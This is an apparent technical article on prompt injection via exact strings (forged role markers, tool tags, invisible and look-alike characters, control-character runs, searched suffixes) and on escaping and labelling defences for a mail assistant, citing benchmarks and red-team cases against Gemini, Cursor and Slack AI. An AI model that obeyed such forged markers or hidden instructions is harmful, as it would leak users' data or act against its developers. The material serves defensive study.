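# Prompt injection with exact strings: how it works and how to defend a deployed language model application

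## How an application turns text from many sources into one stream

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model act against the developer's or user's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page, a document or an email.

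Most prompt injection attacks work through meaning. The text contains a request, which may be cunningly worded, and the model follows it. Some attacks depend on an exact string, a particular sequence of characters whose effect comes from its form as well as its meaning. The simplest example is a copy of one of the markers that separate the speakers in a conversation. A few characters of punctuation can have this effect because of the input the model receives, which looks quite different from what people see on their screens.

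### A mail assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read and send mail. The developer has given it standing instructions to summarise messages, draft replies and never send company documents to outsiders. An employee asks what has come in since lunch. One unread email is from a stranger. It looks like a question about an invoice, but halfway down the sender asks the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address.

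*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same case, an email that tells an agent to wire money to somebody's account. People do run assistants like this. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote about Fernando Irarrázaval, who had connected one to an inbox and invited the public to extract a secret from it by email. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. The result is encouraging, but it is unclear how much it proves.

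### From a list of messages to a row of numbers

In the application's code, the conversation is a list of messages, each with a role and content. The role is the speaker that the application assigns to the text: `system` for the developer's instruction, `user` for the employee's question, `assistant` for the model's output, and `tool` for the output of a program the model has called. When the employee asks about new mail, the model responds with a call to the mail-reading tool. The application runs the tool and adds the stranger's email to the list as the content of a `tool` message.

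A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input, so two pieces of software have to convert the list of messages first. A token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word, and each has a number called its id. The chat template is a short program that writes the messages out one after another, with markers to show where each begins and who is speaking. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and looks up their ids. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, puts it this way: "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

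Alibaba's Qwen models are a convenient example because their format is public. According to Qwen's *核心概念*, a guide to the models' core concepts, each message consists of the marker im_start, the name of the role, a line break, the content and the marker im_end. On Qwen's page for the model Qwen3-8B, a contributor posted the token ids for a short exchange of pleasantries. The id 151644 is im_start, 872 is the word "user", 77091 is "assistant", 198 is a line break and 151645 is im_end. Of the 35 ids in the four messages, only 11 encode what the speakers said, and the rest are formatting.

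In the same format, this is how the mail assistant's conversation stands just before the model writes its summary:

| Text | Who wrote it | Role in the list | Ids that open it in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Developer | system | 151644, the id for "system", 198 |
| Question about new mail | Employee | user | 151644, 872, 198 |
| Call to the mail tool | Model | assistant | 151644, 77091, 198 |
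| The email | Stranger | tool | 151644, 872, 198, then a tool_response tag |
| Nothing yet | Model | assistant | 151644, 77091, 198 |

The last row is an opening with no content, which the template adds to cue the model to write the reply. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the markers.

The employee's question and the stranger's email begin with the same three token ids. According to Qwen's guide, "Tool results are treated as special user messages". Only the tool_response tag inside the turn distinguishes the email from the question.

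Harmony, the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, instead gives a tool result its own message. The message consists of a start marker (id 200006), the name of the tool where the role would go, a message marker (200008), the tool's output, and an end marker (200007). The same email therefore reaches one model in a turn labeled "user" and another in a turn labeled with the name of a program. OpenAI tells developers who use the model through an API, a connection to somebody else's server, that they need not be concerned with the formatting because the server handles it, but someone defending the application should probably still pay it some attention.

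All the formats put text into a single stream. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, contrast this with human experience, in which a person can easily tell their own thoughts from somebody else's speech because the two arrive by different routes. A model's earlier output, the employee's question and the contents of a stranger's email all arrive by the same route, and the markers are the only secure sign of which is which.

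How secure these markers are depends on the software. The ids for im_start and similar markers belong to reserved tokens, which the vocabulary sets aside for structure and which ordinary text should never produce. A stranger can forge a marker by typing the characters of im_start into an email. If the application writes the whole conversation out as one string before tokenizing it, the tokenizer may give the forged marker the same id as the genuine one. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an article for the security company HiddenLayer, describes a safer order, in which the application tokenizes the content of each message as plain text and only then puts the reserved tokens around it.

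In Yeung's ids for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the im_start marker is the single id 200264 when encoded as a reserved token, but six ordinary tokens (27, 91, 321, 10949, 91 and 29) when encoded as plain text. The word "system" after it has the id 17360 in both cases, because role names are ordinary words. A forged marker encoded as plain text therefore loses its special id but still resembles the real one, and experiments on how models infer roles have found that this resemblance can be enough to mislead the model.

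### Who outranks whom

A role label doesn't by itself tell a model whose instructions to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the models of its day to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, so a stranger has as much authority as the owner. It proposes ranking the roles so that when instructions conflict, system outranks user and user outranks tool. OpenAI's Harmony format ranks five roles, which from highest to lowest are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI's API reference likewise gives system and developer instructions precedence over the user's.

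Under this ranking, the developer's ban on sending documents to outsiders applies to the mail assistant even if the employee asks for an exception. Instructions in the stranger's paragraph have no authority, because the paragraph is in a tool result, which has the lowest rank.

The hierarchy is weaker than the comparison with operating systems suggests. An operating system blocks a program that lacks permission, whereas a language model's order of precedence is a habit learned in training, from example conversations in which somebody low in the order tries to override somebody higher and the model's reply sides with the higher one. Nothing in the template or the tokenizer enforces that order.

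Under this hierarchy, if tool text carries no authority, an attacker's obvious move is to pass it off as something the user wrote. Edelman and colleagues call this role spoofing and stress that it exploits the hierarchy instead of trying to get around it. A model that reliably follows its user's instructions will also follow a convincing imitation of them.

### How the markers came about

Roles began as a way to get answers from a language model, not as a security system. Ye and colleagues trace them to the GPT-3 period, around 2020. Models at the time continued whatever text they were given, so they might well respond to a bare question with another question. People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training text contained plenty of dialogue, so an answer was the most likely text to follow "Assistant:". But anyone could type those labels, including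 anyone whose text an application pasted into the prompt.

Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). In September, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 was supposed to translate a passage, but an instruction inside the passage made it print something else. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain such tricks, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", which is still used, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, although the phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May. Willison also traced the weakness to developers building their prompts by joining strings together.

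ChatGPT, which came out later that year, took the labels out of the typist's control and had software insert them. When OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in March 2023, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that the model took a sequence of messages with metadata, which the system still turned into tokens. Qwen's template still follows this format, called Chat Markup Language (ChatML).

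OpenAI warned about forged markers from the beginning, in its technical note on ChatML. The note showed the format both as a structured list, in which the reserved tokens are separate objects from the strings that people write, and as a single raw string. OpenAI called the raw string unsafe because it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax". Since ChatML made the source of each piece of text explicit, OpenAI also saw an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". More than three years later, Edelman and colleagues could still fool every model they tested by combining forged markers with text in the style of a user.

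### Where the comparison with SQL injection stops

OpenAI's note, Willison and *The Instruction Hierarchy* all compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The comparison works well for about half the problem.

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. An unsafe program builds a command by joining a fixed beginning to whatever name a visitor has typed, with the name between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the data ends early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without using the name, so the name can only be a value to compare with other values, whatever characters it contains.

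Letting a forged marker turn into a reserved token is the same kind of mistake as allowing SQL injection. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who warned that tokenizers which recognise special tokens inside input text can create security holes "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". The fix is also similar. If the software keeps structure and content separate until both have been converted to token ids, no string in untrusted text can produce the id of im_start. Every path into the prompt must maintain this separation, and the history of database software suggests that this is hard to do consistently. In March 2024 two US agencies, CISA and the FBI, were still urging manufacturers to stop shipping products with SQL injection flaws, two decades after the fix became widely known.

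The other half of the problem is how the model processes the token ids it receives. SQL's grammar determines whether each character belongs to a command or a value, but the model's input has no such grammar. The model applies the same calculation to every token, and any token can change the probabilities of what comes next.

A developer can't remove the email's influence on the answer, because the employee wants a summary of the email. The developer needs to prevent only certain kinds of influence, and nobody knows how to define those as a rule of syntax. The assistant has to understand the email to be useful, unlike a database, which can store a name without understanding it.

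In 2022, Willison initially hoped for an API with separate fields for instructions and data, similar to a parameterised query. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with two such fields, and that injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that such a solution looked extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion in December 2025.

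### Counting how often an attack works

Without a guarantee that a defense will stop every attack, a defender has to measure how often attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model carries out the injected instruction. If 63 of 630 attacks succeed, the rate is 10%.

*InjecAgent* (2024) is the simpler of two benchmarks that produce such figures. It gives the model one tool result containing an injection and evaluates the response in a single simulated turn. The model doesn't have to choose a tool or finish a longer task.

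To test models on more realistic work, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace with email, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The model has to complete a user's task while the data contains an injection. The first version paired 97 user tasks with the attacker's goals for the same environment, which gave 629 cases. By the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), there were over 900. Ordinary code checks results such as whether money was transferred or an email was sent, because the injection might also manipulate a second model used as a judge.

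A low attack success rate can be misleading. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked on them. A defence can also lower the rate by making the assistant useless, so AgentDojo separately measures how many of the users' own tasks still succeed.

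The measured success rate also depends on the attacker. A test with a fixed set of attacks gives the rate for that set, but an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack until it works. AgentDojo sometimes approximates this by counting a case as lost if any one of several attacks succeeds. Irarrázaval's inbox received 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent and typical of what future attackers will send, the true rate would very likely be below 1 in 2,000. But only about 2,000 people made them, so many attempts came from the same people, and there is no reason to think that the most skilled attackers took part. Willison still advised against deploying such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

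## Listing the strings that have special effects in the system

A test covers only the attacks someone included in it, so the mail assistant's developer needs a list of dangerous strings before measuring anything. The developer can build this list by going through the system one component at a time and identifying the strings that each component treats differently from ordinary text. This works better than collecting strings from published attacks, which produces a long list that soon goes out of date and doesn't show what to do about each entry.

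Six components need checking. The template engine, which runs the chat template, executes any template syntax in an email if a developer pastes the email into the template's code instead of passing it in as a value. The tokenizer reacts to the written form of its reserved tokens. The serving engine, the program that loads the model and handles requests, reacts to placeholders for images and video. The application's parser looks for the pattern that marks a tool call in the model's output. A safety classifier, a separate model that checks text for harmful content, may miss a harmful request with odd strings in the middle. Any text can affect the language model's output, at least slightly.

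If the company runs the model on its own servers, much of the inventory is already in files. The tokenizer's configuration lists the tokens added to the vocabulary, the chat template contains the markers it inserts, and the application's code contains the delimiters and the parser's patterns. The developer can pass each string through the tokenizer as if it had come in an email and check whether it becomes one id or several ordinary ones. If the model is behind an API that accepts only text, the developer can only send the string and observe the response.

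Some strings have special effects because a program matches them exactly, and you can find these by reading the system's files. Other strings, which aren't listed in any file, have effects because the model learned in training to associate them with authority.

The im_start marker works through both the tokenizer's match and what the model has learned about the reserved id. To separate the two effects, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, gave models byte-identical forged markers, first as reserved tokens and then as ordinary tokens. Removing the reserved ids cut the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three model families, but by about 8 points at most in Qwen3-8B, which could recognise the marker from its spelling. A complete list of special strings can therefore reduce the danger more in some models than in others.

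### Strings that software matches

The list starts with reserved markers, which include more than the role markers. Vocabularies also reserve tokens for the start and end of a whole sequence, and reasoning models have markers around their reasoning. If the tokenizer matches a reserved marker inside an email, the sender's text can close the tool result and open a new message attributed to someone else. The serving engine vLLM, which many companies use, passes such a marker to the model as a reserved id, according to Zhan and colleagues.

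HiddenLayer's attack on Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant for mail and documents, involved a situation similar to the mail assistant's. Yeung describes an email that contained the end-of-sequence and beginning-of-sequence markers of Gemma, Google's family of open models, followed by text posing as a system instruction. The testers could then make Gemini show the user whatever they wanted. Because the markers came from a related model, it is unclear whether Gemini's tokenizer treated them as special tokens or Gemini had only learned to recognize text that looks like such markers.

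Tool-protocol markers, such as the tool_call and tool_response tags, are easier to overlook. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes special-token strings as ordinary text, but it applies only to tokens that the configuration declares special. Many configurations declare the role markers special but only add the tool tags to the vocabulary, so a tool tag in an email still becomes a single id even with the option on. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. They found this gap in 33 of the configurations, which are used by 255 of the models. The inventory should therefore include every added token, whether or not it is declared special.

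The application's parser may match the same tags in the model's output. For example, it may run whatever is inside a tool_call tag. If the model quotes an email containing that tag, a parser that doesn't distinguish quoted text from real calls could run the tool call written by the email's sender.

Some matched strings stop the system instead of taking it over. Models that accept images use placeholder tokens to mark where an image belongs. Debian's *CVE-2026-44222*, an entry in a public tracker of security flaws, describes how someone could crash vLLM by typing image or video placeholders into a prompt with no image attached. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) rates it high severity. Vendor test strings have a similar effect. Anthropic publishes a string that makes Claude refuse, so that developers can test how their software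 handles refusals, but a stranger can also paste it into an email that Claude will read.

Special tokens can also interfere with a safety classifier. *MetaBreak* (2025), a study of attacks on online chatbots, describes splitting a sensitive request with special tokens so that a content moderator fails to detect it.

### Strings that a model has learned to obey

A plain label such as "System:" at the start of a line is ordinary text to the tokenizer, but the model may still take it for a change of speaker. Some models have used readable words as their actual separators. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Separator Injection Attack* that a harmless document containing a dialogue can then cause an injection by accident. A forwarded support chat, for example, might be read as new turns in the conversation.

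Li and colleagues gave four open models two small tasks in a single turn, such as classifying a sentence and answering a multiple-choice question. They scored each model from 1 (it did only the first task) to −1 (it did only the second). The average was 0.25 when a line break separated the tasks, which is a mild preference for the first. When they put an extra user separator between the tasks, the average fell to −0.91, so the models nearly always dropped the first task. In the mail assistant, the first task would come from the employee and the second from the stranger.

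Vicuna, one of the four, marks its speakers with the plain word "USER", whereas Llama 3 uses reserved tokens. Vicuna's average with the extra separator was −0.93 and Llama 3's was −0.99, so a readable word had nearly as much effect as a reserved token. All four models are now old.

Developers also invent their own delimiters, often XML-style tags, to mark the parts of a prompt for the model. The tokenizer has no special ids for these, so a copy in untrusted text produces the same tokens as the developer's original. HiddenLayer used this against Cursor, an AI code editor whose leaked system prompt revealed a user_info tag around facts about the user's computer. Yeung explains that the testers could put the same tag anywhere in a code repository, with instructions inside, and the agent would treat those instructions as higher-ranking text.

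Text can also imitate machine output, such as a block of settings, a status message or the result of a tool call. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, analyses a 2024 attack on Slack AI that extracted data from private channels. The attacker's text included a fake error message. The survey also places AgentDojo's best-known attack in this category, because it wraps its request in a tag that makes it look like an official notice to the model.

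A developer can list the delimiters in the application's own code, but an attacker doesn't always need to copy them exactly. Some of the markers HiddenLayer uses to imitate a system prompt come from other companies' models, and others are made up. According to Yeung, models respond to both kinds.

Edelman and colleagues offer a convincing explanation of why a model would obey a marker that its makers never used. In ordinary training conversations, several rules correctly identify who is speaking. A model could find the last reserved token and read the role name after it, which is easy to compute and the only safe rule. It could instead look for the nearest role name that seems to begin a message. Or it could ignore the markers and go by style, since short instructions usually come from users and JSON usually comes from tools. Unless the training data include forgeries, all of these rules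 score almost perfectly, so training does not push the model towards the safe one.

Every model that Edelman and colleagues tested, including models as recent as Claude Opus 5, relied on some mixture of the unsafe rules, so the learned set of strings has no clear boundary. It includes any string that looks enough like a change of speaker, and how close the resemblance must be varies by model.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

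Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. An email can contain a whole instruction written in these characters, while the employee who opens it sees only a question about an invoice. The tokenizer may pass the hidden characters to the model, which may follow the instruction if it can decode them. Damianakis and Psounis mention that a variant of a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hid its text this way.

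In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how readily models follow instructions written in invisible characters. Each of 30 trivia questions had an obvious answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. One encoding wrote each letter as eight zero-width characters representing zeros and ones, so a 12-character instruction took 96 invisible characters. The other used Unicode's tag characters, a disused block with an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter.

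The 8,308 answers from five models depended mostly on whether the model could run code and whether the prompt explained the encoding:

- With neither, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time.
- With code but no explanation, the rate was between 0 and 11%.
- With both, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

The models also differed in which encodings they could read. Given code and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed all the tag-character instructions.

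This is fairly good news for the mail assistant, which can't run code and whose system prompt strangers can't edit. Graves put the explanations of the encoding in the system prompt, but a stranger could try putting one in the visible part of the email. All five models are also at least a generation old, and newer ones may need less help decoding.

Invisible characters share features of both matched and learned effects. The model learns to decode them, but their number is finite, so a filter can match them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories by displaying each in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It found 130 that left no visible trace, though some of these may show up in other programs.

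Deleting all invisible characters would damage legitimate mail because, as Graves notes, Indic scripts and some emoji need zero-width joiners. Removing only the tag characters and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters is safer.

Look-alike characters are visible characters that resemble others, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as a Latin one. They defeat a filter that searches for an exact word, but the model can often still read the word. They are less useful for forging reserved markers, because the tokenizer no longer finds a match. Zhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting a forged template in look-alikes cut the attack success rate on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%. That rate is still too high, presumably because the model had learned the shape of a template.

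### Control characters and searched strings

Two older kinds of string are famous enough that a developer will probably come across them, and the evidence for both is mostly historical.

Security engineers at Dropbox noticed that long runs of control characters could make a model fail to respond to part of its prompt (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023). In *Don't you (forget NLP)*, they put carriage returns, which move the cursor to the start of the line on a terminal, between two questions to GPT-3.5. The model answered both questions when they were separated by one carriage return, but only the second when they were separated by 350.

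The visible sequence `\b`, which programmers type to represent a backspace, worked after 450 repetitions, but 4,000 real backspace characters had no effect. This suggests that the model was not overwriting the earlier text as a terminal would. Nobody could have predicted which form would work from what a backspace is supposed to do.

The engineers then tried a more realistic prompt, which told GPT-3.5 to answer only from a supplied passage and otherwise to say that it didn't know. With about 590 written backspaces before the question, the model named a film that the passage didn't mention. A question about the meaning of life needed about 2,400. The 8,000-token version of GPT-4 resisted, but the 32,000-token version showed similar effects with runs of 10,000 or more. Both models are long out of date, so these results are of little use for predicting how a 2026 model would behave. Capping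 long runs of repeated characters is easy, though Breitenbach and colleagues point out that source code can contain control sequences for legitimate reasons.

Searched strings come from a program that tries changes to a piece of text and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. The result can look like gibberish. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found suffixes that also worked on models they had not used in the search. A blocklist won't work against searched strings, because new searches produce new ones. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token sequences.

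More recent searches look for substitutes for forbidden markers. Zhan and colleagues blocked every reserved id, then tried 115 to 133 other spellings of the markers on each of four open models. The best spelling for each model brought the attack success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of its level without the defence. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. For three of the models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector was close to the reserved token's. *MetaBreak* used the same method to get past filters. An attacker can look up these vectors if the model's weights are public.

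There is little evidence on the newest closed models. Damianakis and Psounis report preliminary work in which a language model repeatedly revised AgentDojo's injections to attack models including GPT-6 Sol. They say this method succeeded at least once on a "high" share of tasks, but give no figure. The language model could change the whole attack, so the result doesn't show that meaningless suffixes still work.

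### Checking the list against PIAtlas

An inventory you make yourself probably has gaps, so it helps to compare it with someone else's. PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. It sorts attacks by how the injected text is built, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the text arrives.

Damianakis and Psounis derived the six classes by reasoning about what a model has to decide before it acts on an instruction, such as where the text comes from and whether there is a good reason to comply. Each class changes the part of the text relevant to one of these decisions and leaves the request unchanged. To compare the scheme with real attacks, they then merged 20 public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 attack instructions.

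Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack templates from this collection, 4,663 from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. One of the two researchers labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes, but the techniques matched exactly for only 56% of the templates. The class labels are therefore more reliable than the technique labels.

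Most of the strings in the inventory fall into two classes. "Structural spoofing" includes role labels, control tokens, fake configuration and counterfeit tool results. It also includes fabricated dialogue, in which the attacker invents an earlier exchange where the assistant agreed to the request. Fabricated dialogue uses the same labels and markers as a forged message, but the developer should test it separately. "Obfuscation" includes invisible characters, look-alikes and meaningless sequences. It also includes translation and rewording, which no list of strings could cover.

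By design, PIAtlas covers only techniques that act on the model. It leaves out the placeholders that crash a serving engine and any text aimed at a separate filter, so a developer who used only PIAtlas would miss them.

The labelled data also suggest that exact strings deserve more attention than they get. Structural spoofing appeared in 35% of the benchmark templates but 76% of the contest templates. For obfuscation, the figures were 5% and 69%. This is only one contest, but its setting is very similar to the mail assistant's. InjecAgent contains no obfuscation, so a good score on it is not evidence that a system resists invisible characters. Only 8 of the 29 earlier schemes that Damianakis and Psounis describe in detail have a category for structural spoofing. The schemes from the US standards agency NIST and the security project OWASP do not have one.

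### The mail assistant's inventory

For the mail assistant, the inventory looks like this. "Operator" means whoever runs the model, either the company itself or an API provider.

| String kind | Component that reacts | Effect on the mail assistant | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template syntax | Template engine | Part of the email runs as template code | Application developer |
| Reserved role markers | Tokenizer, then model | The email closes its tool result and opens a message as the user or system | Operator, in the tokenizer; model's maker, for the learned part |
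| Tool-protocol markers | Tokenizer, model and tool-call parser | The email poses as another tool result, or a quoted tag sets off a tool call | Operator for the tokenizer; application developer for the parser |
| Media placeholders | Serving engine | The server crashes | Engine's maintainers; operator, by updating |
| Vendor test strings | Provider's safety system | The assistant refuses to summarise the inbox | Application developer, by screening mail and handling refusals |
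| Special tokens that break up a harmful request | Safety classifier | The classifier misses the request | Classifier's operator |
| Plain role labels and headings | Model | A stranger's paragraph passes for the employee's request | Model's maker, in part |
| The developer's own delimiters | Model | The email appears to end early, and the rest reads as trusted text | Application developer, by escaping copies; model's maker, for near copies |
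| Fake configuration or tool results | Model | The assistant trusts a false setting or error message | Model's maker, in part |
| Invisible characters | Model, especially if it can run code | The assistant follows text that the employee can't see | Application developer, by filtering |
| Look-alike characters | Word filter, which fails to match | A blocked word reaches the model | Application developer, by converting look-alikes before filtering |
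| Long runs of control characters | Model (shown in 2023) | The assistant loses its instructions | Application developer, by capping repeats |
| Searched strings | Model | The assistant complies for no visible reason | Model's maker, in part |

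## Building the prompt: escaping and labelling untrusted text

Once the developer of the mail assistant knows which strings are dangerous, they must put the stranger's email into the prompt without letting those strings take effect. Escaping rewrites characters so that they lose their structural meaning. Labelling adds markers that show the model which text came from outside. Both take little effort, but neither comes close to the guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database.

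### Why HTML escaping covers a prompt only by accident

Web developers have long escaped untrusted text. In HTML, `<` opens a tag and `&` opens a character code. If a visitor's comment contains `<`, the server writes `&lt;` instead, and the browser displays the bracket without starting a tag. Similarly, the server sends "Tea & cake at noon" as `Tea &amp; cake at noon`, and the reader sees the original line.

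HTML escaping works because the server rewrites every character that matters in HTML, and because the browser follows fixed rules under which `&lt;` never opens a tag. Neither condition holds for a prompt, because chat formats also use characters that HTML escaping doesn't change, such as colons and square brackets, and a language model has no fixed rule about what an escape means.

Applications apply HTML escaping to prompts anyway, because developers often build prompts with tools made for web pages, such as the popular template language Handlebars. Handlebars HTML-escapes a variable in double braces and inserts a variable in triple braces unchanged. Its documentation presents double braces as the safe default, which is true for a web page.

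### The Handlebars study

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, first checked which markers survive this default, without using a model. Handlebars rewrites angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks and equals signs. This breaks ChatML, Llama-3 and XML-style role markers, which all contain angle brackets. "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels and Markdown headings survive because they contain none of the rewritten characters. Llama-2's SYS markers are lost, but its INST markers survive because they use square brackets.

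Rashidi then attacked four models in 16 scenarios, two of them about sorting email. Each prompt contained a secret the model was supposed to keep, a legitimate task and one field the attacker controlled. The attacker tried either to make the model abandon the task and print a code word or to make it reveal the secret. Rashidi tested seven families of attack, including a bare instruction with no markers, in both raw and escaped fields, and ran each combination three times. Including some harmless prompts as a control, the experiment had 5,760 trials and cost $1.63 in total.

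| Model | Task hijacked, raw | Task hijacked, escaped | Secret revealed, raw | Secret revealed, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model mattered far more than the choice of braces. GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to hijack as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a newer model wasn't necessarily safer. Escaping had a statistically significant effect only on hijacking, and only for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

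GPT-4o mini is the most informative of the four, because attackers hijacked it often but not always. These are its hijacking results for each family:

| Attack family | Marker types that survive escaping | Success, raw | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | No markers | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
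| Llama-2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama-3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML role tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping helped most against Llama-3 and Llama-2 markers. It could not have helped against the labels and headings, because it does not change them. Escaping destroyed every forged XML tag, but three quarters of the XML attacks still worked. The attacker's request was still there in plain English, and this model usually follows an instruction even without forged markup.

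Surprisingly, attacks with forged ChatML markers did much worse than attacks with no markers. Rashidi thinks GPT-4o mini doesn't accept ChatML markers inside a message as authoritative. But Rashidi also wrapped the developer's instructions in whichever format the attacker was forging, so the ChatML template may have helped the model keep following them.

This pairing also means that the study didn't test mismatched formats, such as "Human:" labels against a ChatML template. A real attacker could try them, and HiddenLayer found that models respond to markers borrowed from other companies' formats. The developer therefore can't make an application safe by choosing a format that HTML escaping happens to cover.

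The study's four models are all old by now, and its attacks were fixed in advance, so Claude Haiku 4.5's zeros don't show that it would withstand an adaptive attacker. Each percentage in the second table comes from 16 prompts run three times with the model's randomness set to zero, so it carries less information than a percentage from 48 separate prompts would.

The most important limit is that Rashidi sent each conversation as a single user message through an API, so the forged markers reached the model as ordinary text. On a server that turns such markers into reserved tokens, an unescaped field would probably be more dangerous and escaping more valuable. A cleaner fix there is to have the tokenizer encode the email as plain text.

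### Models can read through an escape

Suppose the developer escapes exactly the right characters. The model may still treat them as structure.

Many tools return their results in JSON, which uses quotation marks to separate the fields of a record. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the tool puts a backslash in front of it, and any JSON parser then treats the mark as part of the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) hid fake records behind such escaped quotation marks and asked models simple questions about the data, such as who wrote the first comment. Six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, returned the attacker's data in 31 to 43% of the attacks. When the fake records used dollar signs, which no JSON parser accepts as quotation marks, GPT-5.2 still returned the attacker's data in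 39% of the attacks.

For the mail assistant, one email from a stranger can therefore look like two, with the second apparently from the finance director. The email needn't contain any instruction to the model, so telling the model to ignore instructions in emails doesn't address the problem. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of forgery to make three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mistake a stranger's GitHub comment for one by the project's maintainer.

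Stripping out everything that looks like a delimiter works against this attack but damages the data. It cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less for all six models, but it also cut the share of correct answers on benign data from 81–85% to 68–72%. That is a large loss for an assistant that has to read mail accurately.

### Escaping has to match the program that reads next

A prompt may pass through several programs on its way to the model, and an escape protects only the program it was written for. In Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building AI applications, developers can write a prompt with message tags, which an XML parser turns into a list of messages with roles. An email that contained a closing tag could end its own message and start a new one with the system role.

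Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) describes the fix. Semantic Kernel HTML-encodes everything it inserts, so the parser keeps the email inside its message. The framework then decodes the text, so the model receives the original characters.

This is sensible, because the escape was there to protect the parser, and decoding leaves harmless text as its author wrote it. But a developer who sees `&lt;` in the rendered template may wrongly assume that the model will see it too. The drop from 56% to 12% that Rashidi measured for Llama-3 markers probably wouldn't happen in an application built this way, because decoding restores the markers before they reach the model.

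Liquid, another template language that Semantic Kernel supports, marks roles with a name and a colon, which HTML escaping leaves unchanged. *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Liquid Templates* (LittleLittleCloud, 2024), a change to the framework's code, replaces each colon in untrusted text with a character code and restores the colons after the framework has identified the roles. It then HTML-encodes the text, because a later parser always decodes it. Otherwise, an email explaining how to write `&amp;` on a web page would reach the model with a bare ampersand instead.

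The opposite mistake is to escape twice. "Tea & cake" becomes `Tea &amp;amp; cake`, and a single decoding leaves `Tea &amp; cake`. Company names with ampersands then appear garbled in summaries, and links with ampersands between their parameters may break when the assistant copies them into a reply. Users are likely to report these errors as sloppiness by the assistant, and a developer in a hurry may respond by turning escaping off.

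One harmless test email can expose both mistakes. The developer sends "Tea & cake at noon" and looks at the final text that goes to the model, not at the template's output:

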